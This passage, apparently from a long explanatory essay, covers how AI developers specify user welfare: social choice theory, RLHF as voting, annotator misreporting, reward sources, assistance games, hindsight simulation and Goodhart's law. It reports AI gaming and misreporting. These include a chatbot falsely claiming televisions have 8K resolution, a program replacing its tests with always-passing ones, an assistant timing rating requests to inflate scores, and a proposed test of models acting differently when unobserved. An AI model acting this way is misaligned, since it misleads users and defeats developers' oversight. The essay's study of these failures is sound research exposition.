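apart from an added constant, where uᵢ is person i's utility and every weight aᵢ is positive. The theorem does not show that the weights are equal. That takes a further argument for impartiality and a way to compare one person's utility with another's.

Suppose a coin toss will give one of two people a utility of 9 and the other 1, while the alternative gives both of them 4 for certain. Each expects 5 from the toss, so both prefer it. If society applies the product or the worst-off rule to the final outcomes, it chooses the certain 4s and overrides a unanimous preference. If it applies either rule to the expected utilities, it chooses the toss but values it more highly than either of its possible outcomes, which violates expected utility theory.

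Some critics would drop that condition on society. Peter Diamond, another economist, argued in 1967 that when two people have equal claims to something only one can have, tossing a coin is better than just giving it to one of them. A sum of utilities rates these two options as equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who doubt that one scale can represent a person's values, would reject the condition on individuals. Amartya Sen objected that a utility function derived from choices under risk may not measure welfare. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but the husband and wife probably disagree about how likely the restaurant is to survive.

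Harsanyi's result matters for AI because a system that maximises expected reward already satisfies his condition on society's preferences. If its developers also want it to respect unanimous preferences between risky prospects, they must use a weighted sum of people's utilities, but they still have to choose the weights and the utilities.

### Arrow's theorem and rankings

Developers often have only rankings or comparisons, which do not show how much better one option is than another. Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a social ranking. As Conitzer and colleagues summarise his conditions, the rule must work for any set of individual rankings, and the social ranking must be complete and free of cycles. If everyone prefers A to B, the social ranking must place A above B. The social ranking of A and B must depend only on how individuals rank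 those two options against each other, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which society always adopts one particular person's preferences, satisfies all these conditions.

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters: 4 rank the options ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The head-to-head results form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The ranked pairs method drops the narrowest of these victories, A's over B, so B wins. If A, B and C were three answers to the woman who wonders whether to leave her husband, each answer would win under one of the methods.

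These three methods avoid dictatorship by giving up independence, which Conitzer and colleagues consider the general lesson for rankings. A developer can instead drop the requirement that the rule work for any set of rankings. If people disagree along only one dimension, such as how cautious advice should be, and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal, majority voting with an odd number of voters produces no cycles. A developer can also give up the complete social ranking and choose the answer by lottery. The sum, the product and the worst-off rule avoid the theorem because they use welfare scores, which contain more information than Arrow allowed.

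### Preference training is already a vote

A company that trains an AI system on feedback from many people uses a voting rule, even if it has never thought about one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators choose between pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model, a learned score that predicts these choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the result as a "hidden ballot" in the training loss.

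In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when annotators have different preferences and the model does not know who made each choice, the learned reward ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. Here, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

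In their example, an assistant helps students apply to college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose these well-off users make up 80 per cent of all users and each loses 1 unit of welfare from reading about the grant, while each of the others gains 10. Mentioning the grant raises average welfare by 1.2 units, but it wins only 20 per cent of comparisons, so training discourages it. The savings decision has the same problem. Two people rank X first and one ranks it last, so the Borda count is 4 for X, 3 for Z and 2 for Y. These scores are the same whether the wife would lose a holiday or her retirement under X.

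Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The Borda count recovers that order if disagreement affects every answer in the same random way. Where it departs from the average, it tends to give less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students but also limits the influence of fanatics.

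Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, which critics say rewards blandness. Adding a near-copy of an answer can also change the winner. If three annotators prefer answer A to answer B and two prefer B to A, A wins. If a slightly worse paraphrase of B is then added, and everyone ranks it just below B, A gets 6 points and B gets 7, so B wins although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Language models produce many paraphrases, so this could easily happen in training. Weighting answers by how unusual they are helps, but someone must then decide when two answers count as similar. Real reward models can also do worse than the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model restricted to a simple form can rank one answer above another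 that every annotator preferred.

### How much average welfare the vote can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and β again describes how reliably users choose the answer they like better. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means the method could deliver as little as half the achievable average utility.

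Some distortion is unavoidable if each user provides one comparison. Suppose that β = 5 and that about 20 per cent of users give one answer a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The remaining users give that answer 0 and all the others 0.1. The minority chooses its favourite almost every time, while the majority chooses against it only slightly more often than chance, so every pair of answers splits the vote evenly. The votes therefore don't show that the minority's favourite has an average utility of about 0.20 and each of the others only 0.08. In general, when there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)·(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), which is about 2.5 for β = 5 and close to β/2 for larger values.

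Developers usually also keep the trained model close to the one they started from, and this changes the results.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on change | Distortion when the model must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per user | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF | at least about β, at most of order β² | can grow exponentially with β |

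Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons, and it does so without a reward model. For the 23 voters above, that mixture gives A a probability of 3/11, B 7/11, and C, the Borda winner, only 1/11. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), some of the links between such methods and social choice come from preprints and are not settled practice.

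RLHF's exponential loss comes from an unusual case in which nearly all the comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model learns little about how the other two answers compare, but training has to choose between them, and it picks one that a tiny minority loves over one that most people like slightly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, traced the loss to this mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model gives. When the two match, the distortion of RLHF (with a cap on rewards) is within a constant factor of the best possible, and the paper describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. So a developer can remove much of the danger by collecting comparisons between answers from the model it is about to train. But even a distortion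 of 1 guarantees only a high average, and option X has the highest average in the savings table.

A developer who prefers the product or the worst-off rule needs more data from each person. If a group splits evenly between two answers, its members may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one answer and half the other. One comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can, under mild conditions, reveal the distribution of preferences, which is enough to apply any of the rules.

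### What annotators gain by misreporting

People who know how the vote works can exploit it by misstating their preferences. Nine of the 23 voters rank the options BCA, but C narrowly wins the Borda count. If two of those nine put C last instead of second, C drops to 23 points and their favourite, B, wins with 24.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one annotator who misreports their preferences can eliminate almost all of the achievable welfare. In the worst case, this annotator disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody, including the annotator, cares about. This distorts the estimate of the annotators' preferences and moves the policy towards what that annotator wants. The proof concerns one particular method for combining annotators' preferences, so it shows that such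 a loss is possible but not how often it happens.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any such method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable welfare. Their proof relies on a form of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in which a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Random dictatorship, the main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), draws one person at random and follows their report. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's report is used only if they are drawn, and it then determines the outcome by itself. In the savings case, random dictatorship would choose X two times in three and Y otherwise, and never the compromise Z.

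Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a less demanding, approximate protection against misreported preferences. Their method estimates each annotator's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of the answers. If five annotators weight a feature at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, the median is 4, and it stays at 4 if the last one claims 90, while the mean would rise from 4.6 to 20.8. The method approaches the best policy as annotators and data increase, but only if the available policies can vary each feature independently and each annotator makes enough comparisons. A company would also have to record which annotator made each choice, which ordinary reward modelling does not require.

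### One aggregate or several policies

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose their voting rules deliberately. They expect this to make the system fairer, to improve answers to factual questions because a varied group is less likely to miss something, and to increase public acceptance. Social choice also offers methods for earlier decisions, such as selecting a representative panel when it is impossible to ask everyone. Gabriel similarly thinks the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than to identify and encode the one true moral theory.

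But an explicit rule can still be the wrong choice if it produces one policy for everybody. The college assistant could ask about family income and mention the Pell Grant to those who might qualify, so neither group would have to outvote the other. Halpern and colleagues review methods that train separate reward models for different groups, adapt one model to each user, or present several answers side by side. They also report a concern that personalisation will narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold.

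Personalisation works when people want different things for themselves. It does not help the wife, who isn't talking to the assistant. An assistant that had learned the husband's preferences perfectly would recommend X. When an answer mainly affects the person asking, a company can avoid most of the conflict by letting policies differ between users. When an answer puts other people's money, health or safety at risk, the company still needs a common rule that takes account of people outside the conversation, and it can't get their scores from the user's ratings.

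## Turning the target into a training signal

Suppose the company has chosen life satisfaction over a year as its measure, and a rule for weighing users against the other people its answers affect. It still can't train on that target directly. Training tries many answers and needs a score for each one almost immediately, while a survey yields one number per user per year, and that number also reflects everything else that happened to the user. The company needs a training signal, a score it can compute quickly that rises when the yearly figure would rise. Developers can produce one in five main ways, which they often combine.

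| Source of the signal | What people write | What software learns | Main cost | Where welfare drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | Every term and its weight | Only the policy | Experts' time and repeated revision | Anything the terms omit or mismeasure |
| Comparisons | Instructions for annotators | A score for any answer | Thousands of judgements | Anything annotators can't see or foresee |
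| Behaviour | Assumptions about how people err | Goals that would explain people's actions | A model of human behaviour and heavy computation | Mistakes and habits that look like preferences |
| Written principles | A text in ordinary language | How the text applies to cases | Careful drafting and checks on AI judges | Vague terms and unseen consequences |
| Hindsight | The outcomes that evaluators should see | A score that reflects outcomes | A simulation or a wait for each answer | Outcomes that the simulation misses |

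### Rewards written by hand

A developer could write a formula that adds points when an answer recommends seeing a doctor for worrying symptoms, and subtracts points for false statements and excessive length. The main advantage of such a formula is that anyone can read it and object to it.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three errors in formulas of this kind and illustrates them with traffic control. Suppose a city wants short commutes and little acceleration, because acceleration adds to carbon emissions. The formula can include both goals but weight them wrongly, for example by giving acceleration too little weight. It can use the wrong concept, such as rewarding high average speed instead of short commutes. Its scope can also be too narrow. If it measures speed only on highways, the system can push congestion onto local streets.

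The speed error matters because stopping one car can raise the average. Suppose ten cars are on a highway and an eleventh is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 85 km/h, the average speed is 85. If it stays stopped on the ramp and the others drive at 100, the average is about 91, but the eleventh driver never arrives. Pan and colleagues saw this happen in a traffic simulator. Small models learned to merge the cars they controlled, while larger ones learned to stop them on the ramp.

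They tested nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. Five led to policies that did badly on the true reward. Wrong weights caused this in one of four cases, the wrong concept in three of four, and the wrong scope in the only case tested. Nine cases are too few to establish rates, but the pattern makes sense, because a term with too little weight still discourages extreme neglect and a missing term doesn't. Using an established measure doesn't prevent the problem. The glucose reward used a risk score that medical researchers had developed, but it ignored the cost of treatment.

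The assistant's formula could go wrong in the same ways. It might weight brevity so heavily that the woman with chest pain gets a curt reply. It might count mentions of a doctor instead of whether she gets care in time. Or it might count only effects on the person typing, leaving out the wife whose savings are at risk. A developer can correct each error after noticing it, but for open-ended advice the corrections have no obvious end.

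### Rewards learned from comparisons

Many people who couldn't write a formula for good advice to a woman wondering whether to leave her husband could still read two answers and say which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on that ability. It fits a reward model to people's choices between answers, then trains the language model to score highly on that reward model.

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

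P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give each answer a probability of one half of being chosen, and a larger gap makes the choice more predictable.

Suppose the man with the restaurant plan could get three answers. Answer A praises the plan, B advises against it, and C suggests investing a small part of the savings. Annotators prefer A to B 80 per cent of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, so the gap between their scores is ln 4, or about 1.39. They prefer A to C two times in three, which is odds of 2 to 1 and a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. If we set B's score at 0, C scores 0.69 and A scores 1.39. The formula predicts that annotators would prefer C to B two times in three, although nobody has compared them. The method is useful because a limited number of comparisons can yield scores for answers that no annotator has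 read.

Software finds the scores through small corrections. After each comparison, it raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the formula gave to the opposite choice. With the scores above, a vote for A over B moves each score by 0.2 units, and a vote for B moves each by 0.8. Eighty votes for A and twenty for B therefore leave the scores unchanged (80 × 0.2 = 20 × 0.8).

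In the second stage, training usually maximises the average score minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. If λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty and r is an answer's score, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the praise and the warning are the only possible answers, and the starting model is equally likely to give either. With λ = 1, the trained model praises the plan 80 per cent of the time, the same rate at which annotators preferred the praise. This rises to 94 per cent with λ = 0.5 and 99.6 per cent with λ = 0.25. A weak penalty can therefore lead the assistant to give almost everyone an answer that a fifth of annotators rejected.

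The scores also have no natural zero. Adding 10 to all three leaves every prediction unchanged, because the formula uses only differences. A high score therefore means that people preferred an answer to the alternatives, and all the answers may have been bad for the user.

The score may also fail to track welfare for other reasons. Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that the optimisation methods come from control engineering, where an action in a given state earns a fixed reward. People's preferences drift, even during a long labelling session, and depend on how a screen displays the choices. The score also reduces many considerations to one number. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward as a weighted mix of true acceptability and a spurious feature that annotators happened to reward. If acceptability has a weight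 of 0.7 and a confident tone has 0.3, a careful answer with 0.8 for acceptability and 0.2 for confidence scores 0.62, while a worse but more confident answer with 0.6 and 0.9 scores 0.69.

Someone also has to decide what annotators should look for. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) quotes a claim by DeepMind researchers that learning from feedback is neutral between ethical outlooks if there is enough feedback. That may be true of the algorithm, but whoever selects and instructs the annotators still makes ethical choices. Those choices are at least visible in a hand-written formula, whereas they were mostly hidden in reward models, which companies had rarely released or rigorously evaluated when the paper was written.

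### Inferring what people want from what they do

A developer can observe people's behaviour and infer which goals would explain it, instead of asking them to judge answers. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. It is attractive for capturing welfare because what someone does over months may reveal more than a rating she gives in a few seconds. But people also make mistakes, and the software has to separate those from their goals.

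Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how hard that separation is. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all her biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). The paper proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

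For the lonely user who talks to the assistant every evening, at least three explanations fit perfectly:

- She wants nothing, and this is simply how she behaves.
- She wants exactly what she does at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants the opposite at every moment, and always gets it wrong.

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the problem remains even if the observer can predict everything she will do. If the assistant picks one explanation of her behaviour and serves the corresponding goals, nothing she does can rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

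Preferring the simplest explanation is unlikely to single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Every explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The three odd explanations are close to this minimum because they add only a few instructions. A sensible explanation needs more detail, for instance that she wants friends but puts off ringing them. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also produces a rival of about the same length with opposite goals. This part of the argument is less secure than the first proof, because program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one.

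Behaviour is still useful evidence despite this result, but someone has to supply assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake, because no amount of observation can. People make such assumptions all the time, and often agree that a friend is being irrational. A developer could, for example, treat choices that people later regret as probable errors. That rule is sensible, but it adds the developer's own judgement about welfare.

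Assistance games put the inference inside the interaction. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward, but only the human knows what it is. Both try to maximise the expected value of

Σ γ^(t−1) · R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the situation at step t, a_H and a_R are the human's and the assistant's actions, θ (theta) is the human's goal and γ (gamma) is a discount on later rewards. The assistant has to infer θ from what the human does.

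This gives the AI a reason to ask questions. Suppose it is 60 per cent sure which of two letters the man wants for his bank. The right letter earns a reward of 1, the wrong one earns −1, and asking a question subtracts 0.2. Guessing gives an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while asking first gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The AI should write the letter without asking only if it is more than 90 per cent sure. It also has no reason to flatter him, because its reward depends on his actual goal, not his rating.

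The calculation becomes enormous when there are many possible goals and steps. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) made the largest advance so far in *AssistanceZero*, where they trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. Only the human sees the plan for the house, and there are more than 10^400 possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. A standard reinforcement learning method largely failed because most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong and reduce its reward, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to predict rewards and the human's next actions, and used those predictions to search through possible sequences of actions.

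When working with a simulated human, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house. The human's building actions fell from 200 to 158, and the share of the house completed rose from 71 to 80 per cent. Real participants also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

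A house plan is a much easier target than a good life, though. The game assumes that the human knows θ. The player knows exactly which house she wants, but the lonely user may not know what would be good for her. The game also requires an accurate model of how people act on their goals, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies here too. It also doesn't include the wife whose savings are at stake as a player.

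Computation is also still an obstacle. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the general planning problem is still too hard to solve while an assistant is running, and the paper solves it exactly only when a single step can resolve the uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both players to learn near-optimal policies in a repeated version of the game. Laidlaw and colleagues hope that assistance games will eventually replace learning from ratings in language models, but their evidence comes from Minecraft.

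### Written principles

A developer can also describe the target in ordinary language and have a language model apply the description. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a set of principles, and developers train it on the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and developers train the reward model on its choices instead of human votes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that training on such AI feedback works about as well as training on human feedback. AI comparisons also cost much less than human ones, so developers can put more of their effort into writing the principles.

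Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is a long essay that explains the company's reasons and leaves most cases to judgement. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, without being paternalistic. Anthropic accepts reliance that a user would endorse on reflection; for example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the user having other sources of support.

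OpenAI's Model Spec is more like a set of rules, with authority running from OpenAI through developers to users. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on users' ties to the real world, which discourages language that might isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on the assistant. Under the Spec, models also should not pursue benefits to humanity on their own initiative. Concern for welfare therefore shapes behaviour mainly through how models interpret instructions and through limits on what they may do, whereas Anthropic presents care for the user as part of the character it wants Claude to have.

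Both documents support encouraging the lonely user to call her friend, but they leave many of the earlier questions open. A hedonist and a defender of objective lists can both endorse "long-term flourishing" and still disagree about what it requires. A general commitment to users' independence doesn't settle whether the assistant should end a chat by inviting her to come back, as nearly every model did in the ImpactBench conversations described earlier. The AI judge also sees only a transcript, so, like a human annotator, it has to guess what happens to her afterwards.

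Publishing a constitution makes the choices in it easier to challenge. Critics can object to a particular sentence, or show that a model's behaviour contradicts it, which they can't do with the numbers inside a reward model.

### Feedback after the outcome

When annotators rate advice straight away, they have to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort the prediction. A cheerful assessment of the restaurant gets a better rating because it makes success seem likely. Liang and colleagues propose getting the rating after the evaluator has seen the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and exposing people to bad ones would be unethical, so their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), simulates the outcomes.

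A simulated user talks to a chatbot and makes a decision. A world model then generates what happens next, and an evaluator rates the chatbot after seeing the result. The simulated outcome must not depend on the chatbot's claims. If the chatbot says that a television has 8K resolution, the simulated customer may buy it, but the world model looks up the real resolution, so exaggerating doesn't improve the chatbot's rating. This use of prediction resembles the consequence check, but happens during training instead of before each answer.

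Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer could not. Buying nothing gave the customer a utility of 0, and buying an unsuitable product gave −1. For a suitable product, the utility was the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,600 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 got 0.625. A larger language model played both the customer and the world model and supplied about 11,000 comparisons per task.

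For a chatbot built on Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction almost to its maximum (0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1), while the customer's utility fell to −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings instead led to lower satisfaction (0.41) but higher utility (0.18). The method still worked when the chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, with a utility of 0.12.

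Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots based on a later model, Llama-3-8B.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the chat, although one left its customers far worse off. A company that collected only those ratings could not have told the chatbots apart. Among the five approaches, this is the best evidence that changing the training signal can improve what happens to people after they take advice.

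The task suited the method unusually well, because a product either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and a table of features contained the answer. No such table exists for the friend's restaurant, so the world model would have to rely on general failure rates and the man's description, which may be as optimistic as the chatbot's. The researchers also assigned the participants' shopping requirements, so the study didn't test whether people's own wishes were good for them.

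A simulation also has to reach far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues show that if rewards at each step vary by at most 1, stopping after N steps can misjudge the difference between two policies by up to γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The bound covers only what happens after the simulation stops, and errors in the simulated steps add to it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes will need something more elaborate, and a marriage or a year of loneliness is surely such a process.

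### Whether language models have solved the problem

Language models learn a great deal about human values from text, and could even supply some of the assumptions about human error needed to infer people's values from their behaviour. Researchers therefore disagree about how much of the specification problem remains.

Matthew Barnett's argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* depends on distinguishing between a system that understands human values but may not reveal what it knows, one that gives developers a function they can query to reliably tell good outcomes from bad, and one that cares about those outcomes enough for them to guide what it does. Barnett thinks researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, once expected such a function to be hard to build. GPT-4 seemed to him "probably on a path towards an adequate solution",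 meaning one about as good as human judgement. On this view, developers could soon ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the value function that nobody had managed to write.

Barnett's claim is narrower than the one people often attribute to him. He said that the problem was not completely solved, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. A year later, he restated the point in terms of behaviour, saying that many people around 2015 had expected an AI system to follow a flawed goal literally, whereas language models usually do what the user meant.

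Yudkowsky replies that he was always talking about what a system values, not what it understands. This does little to challenge the query function, but the argument behind it is more important. A system with false beliefs makes bad predictions, so training for accurate prediction tends to correct those beliefs. But a system can predict the world well with almost any preferences, so good preferences need their own training signal. Critics answer that developers control the training signal and can penalise bad choices just as they penalise bad predictions. That seems right wherever developers can recognise a bad choice.

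*Reward Function Design* argues that nearly all current reward functions depend only on visible behaviour, so a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. The post also distinguishes reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation. A program that earns full marks by replacing its tests with ones that always pass is reward hacking. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns goals that match the reward in training but diverge from it in new situations. The post's example is people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although their brains would find it highly rewarding. An AI system that disregarded its reward in the same way could be a serious problem for its developer. Barnett's query function would help with reward hacking but would not by itself prevent goal misgeneralisation.

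The shopping experiment partly supports each side. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings was given the product features but still told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on a bad signal led it to misstate facts it had. But the fix used a language model to judge simulated outcomes, which is close to what Barnett had in mind.

Barnett's position would gain support if models judged unfamiliar outcomes as careful human panels do, particularly strange outcomes that an optimiser had found by searching for high scores. ImpactBench offers a little evidence of this kind, since its automated judge usually agreed with the expert majority. However, the judge was assessing ordinary conversations, and no system had optimised its answers against it. It would be more convincing if users of an assistant trained on a model's verdicts were more satisfied with their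 lives a year later. Verdicts that changed with the wording of the question or with flattering descriptions of an outcome would count against Barnett's position.

To test for a gap between knowing and acting, researchers could have one model both judge conversations and take part in them, then count how often it does what it condemns as a judge. They could repeat the test when the model has reason to think nobody will check. A large gap, or one that widened when checking seemed unlikely, would support Yudkowsky's view. HumaneBench comes close to this test, because most of its models turned harmful when told to ignore human interests, which they presumably understood as well as before. But they were following an instruction, so the result may show only that training led them to put obedience above welfare. A small gap would be encouraging evidence about current assistants but weaker evidence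 about far more capable systems, whose plans may take them into situations their training never covered.

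## Why optimisation breaks a nearly correct objective

Suppose the company's training signal is good but not perfect. Among the answers the assistant usually gives, those that score higher are generally better, so training it harder improves its advice up to a point. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* includes an example with only three possible answers to a question, which is simple enough that we can calculate what happens beyond that point.

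### Three answers and one reward

The example is abstract, but imagine that the answers are replies to the man with the restaurant plan.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the risks carefully | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Stays vague | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Promises success | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent a spurious feature, such as a confident tone. Before training, average quality is 0.743, and the correlation between reward and quality is about 0.88, which most developers would be very happy with. The reward is seriously wrong about only one answer, which the model gives one time in fifty.

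Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ), as in ordinary RLHF. A smaller λ means more optimisation pressure. Applying this to the three answers gives the following averages.

| λ | Average reward | Average quality | Share of answers that promise success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 4% |
| 0.035 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 7% |
| 0.01 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 23% |
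| 0.005 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 69% |
| Approaching 0 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 100% |

At first, training mostly replaces vague answers with careful ones, and quality rises. Once few vague answers remain, the reward can rise further only if promises of success replace careful answers. A promise of success earns just 0.02 more reward than a careful answer, but under strong enough pressure even that gap makes the model almost certain to promise success. When λ is below about 0.008, the man would get better advice from the untrained model. The average reward rises all the way down the table, so a developer who watched only the reward wouldn't notice when quality began to fall.

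### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of this failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

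Regressional Goodhart arises whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Similarly, the company might try many versions of its assistant and keep the one whose users report the highest life satisfaction. Part of that version's lead will be luck. If luck accounts for half the variation in the scores, and both luck and true quality are normally distributed, a version that scored 0.4 points above average is probably only about 0.2 points better. Its users still gain, but less than the company expected. *Embedded Agency* says this form seems the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for the expected luck.

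How harmful this is depends on the size of the rare errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the error is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, the law is strong, and among the very highest scores a higher score tends to mean a worse result. A rating that is often slightly wrong may therefore be safer to optimise than one that is usually exact but occasionally far too high.

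In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves the system outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. For example, people who talk to the assistant for an hour a week might be less lonely than people who never do, because they use it to rehearse difficult conversations. The company could not infer anything from that about people who talk to it for six hours a day. The three-answer example is also a case of extremal Goodhart, since its high correlation comes from the two common answers and training moves towards the third. *Embedded Agency* considers this form harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply as the system becomes more powerful.

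The causal form occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. Or suppose that happy users end their conversations early because they have friends to meet. A company that noticed the pattern might reward short conversations. Its assistant would then learn to cut lonely people off, but they would still have no friends to meet.

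In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the proxy. If the assistant recommends restaurants based on how happy customers say they are, owners have a reason to buy reviews. The policy can also game the proxy. An assistant that learned to ask for a rating only after the user had mentioned good news would raise its ratings without helping anyone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its experiments were unlikely to capture this sort of manipulation because the models were not powerful enough, and cautions that its findings might break down for models that are. Today's models are much more capable than those of 2022, so that caution applies more strongly now.

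### When a reward is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines precisely what it would mean for an imperfect proxy never to mislead a developer. A proxy is hackable if a system could switch policies in a way that raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward, and unhackable if no such switch exists.

They proved that when a system can choose any policy, including policies that pick actions at random with chosen probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as showing that "essentially no unhackable pairs of reward functions exist".

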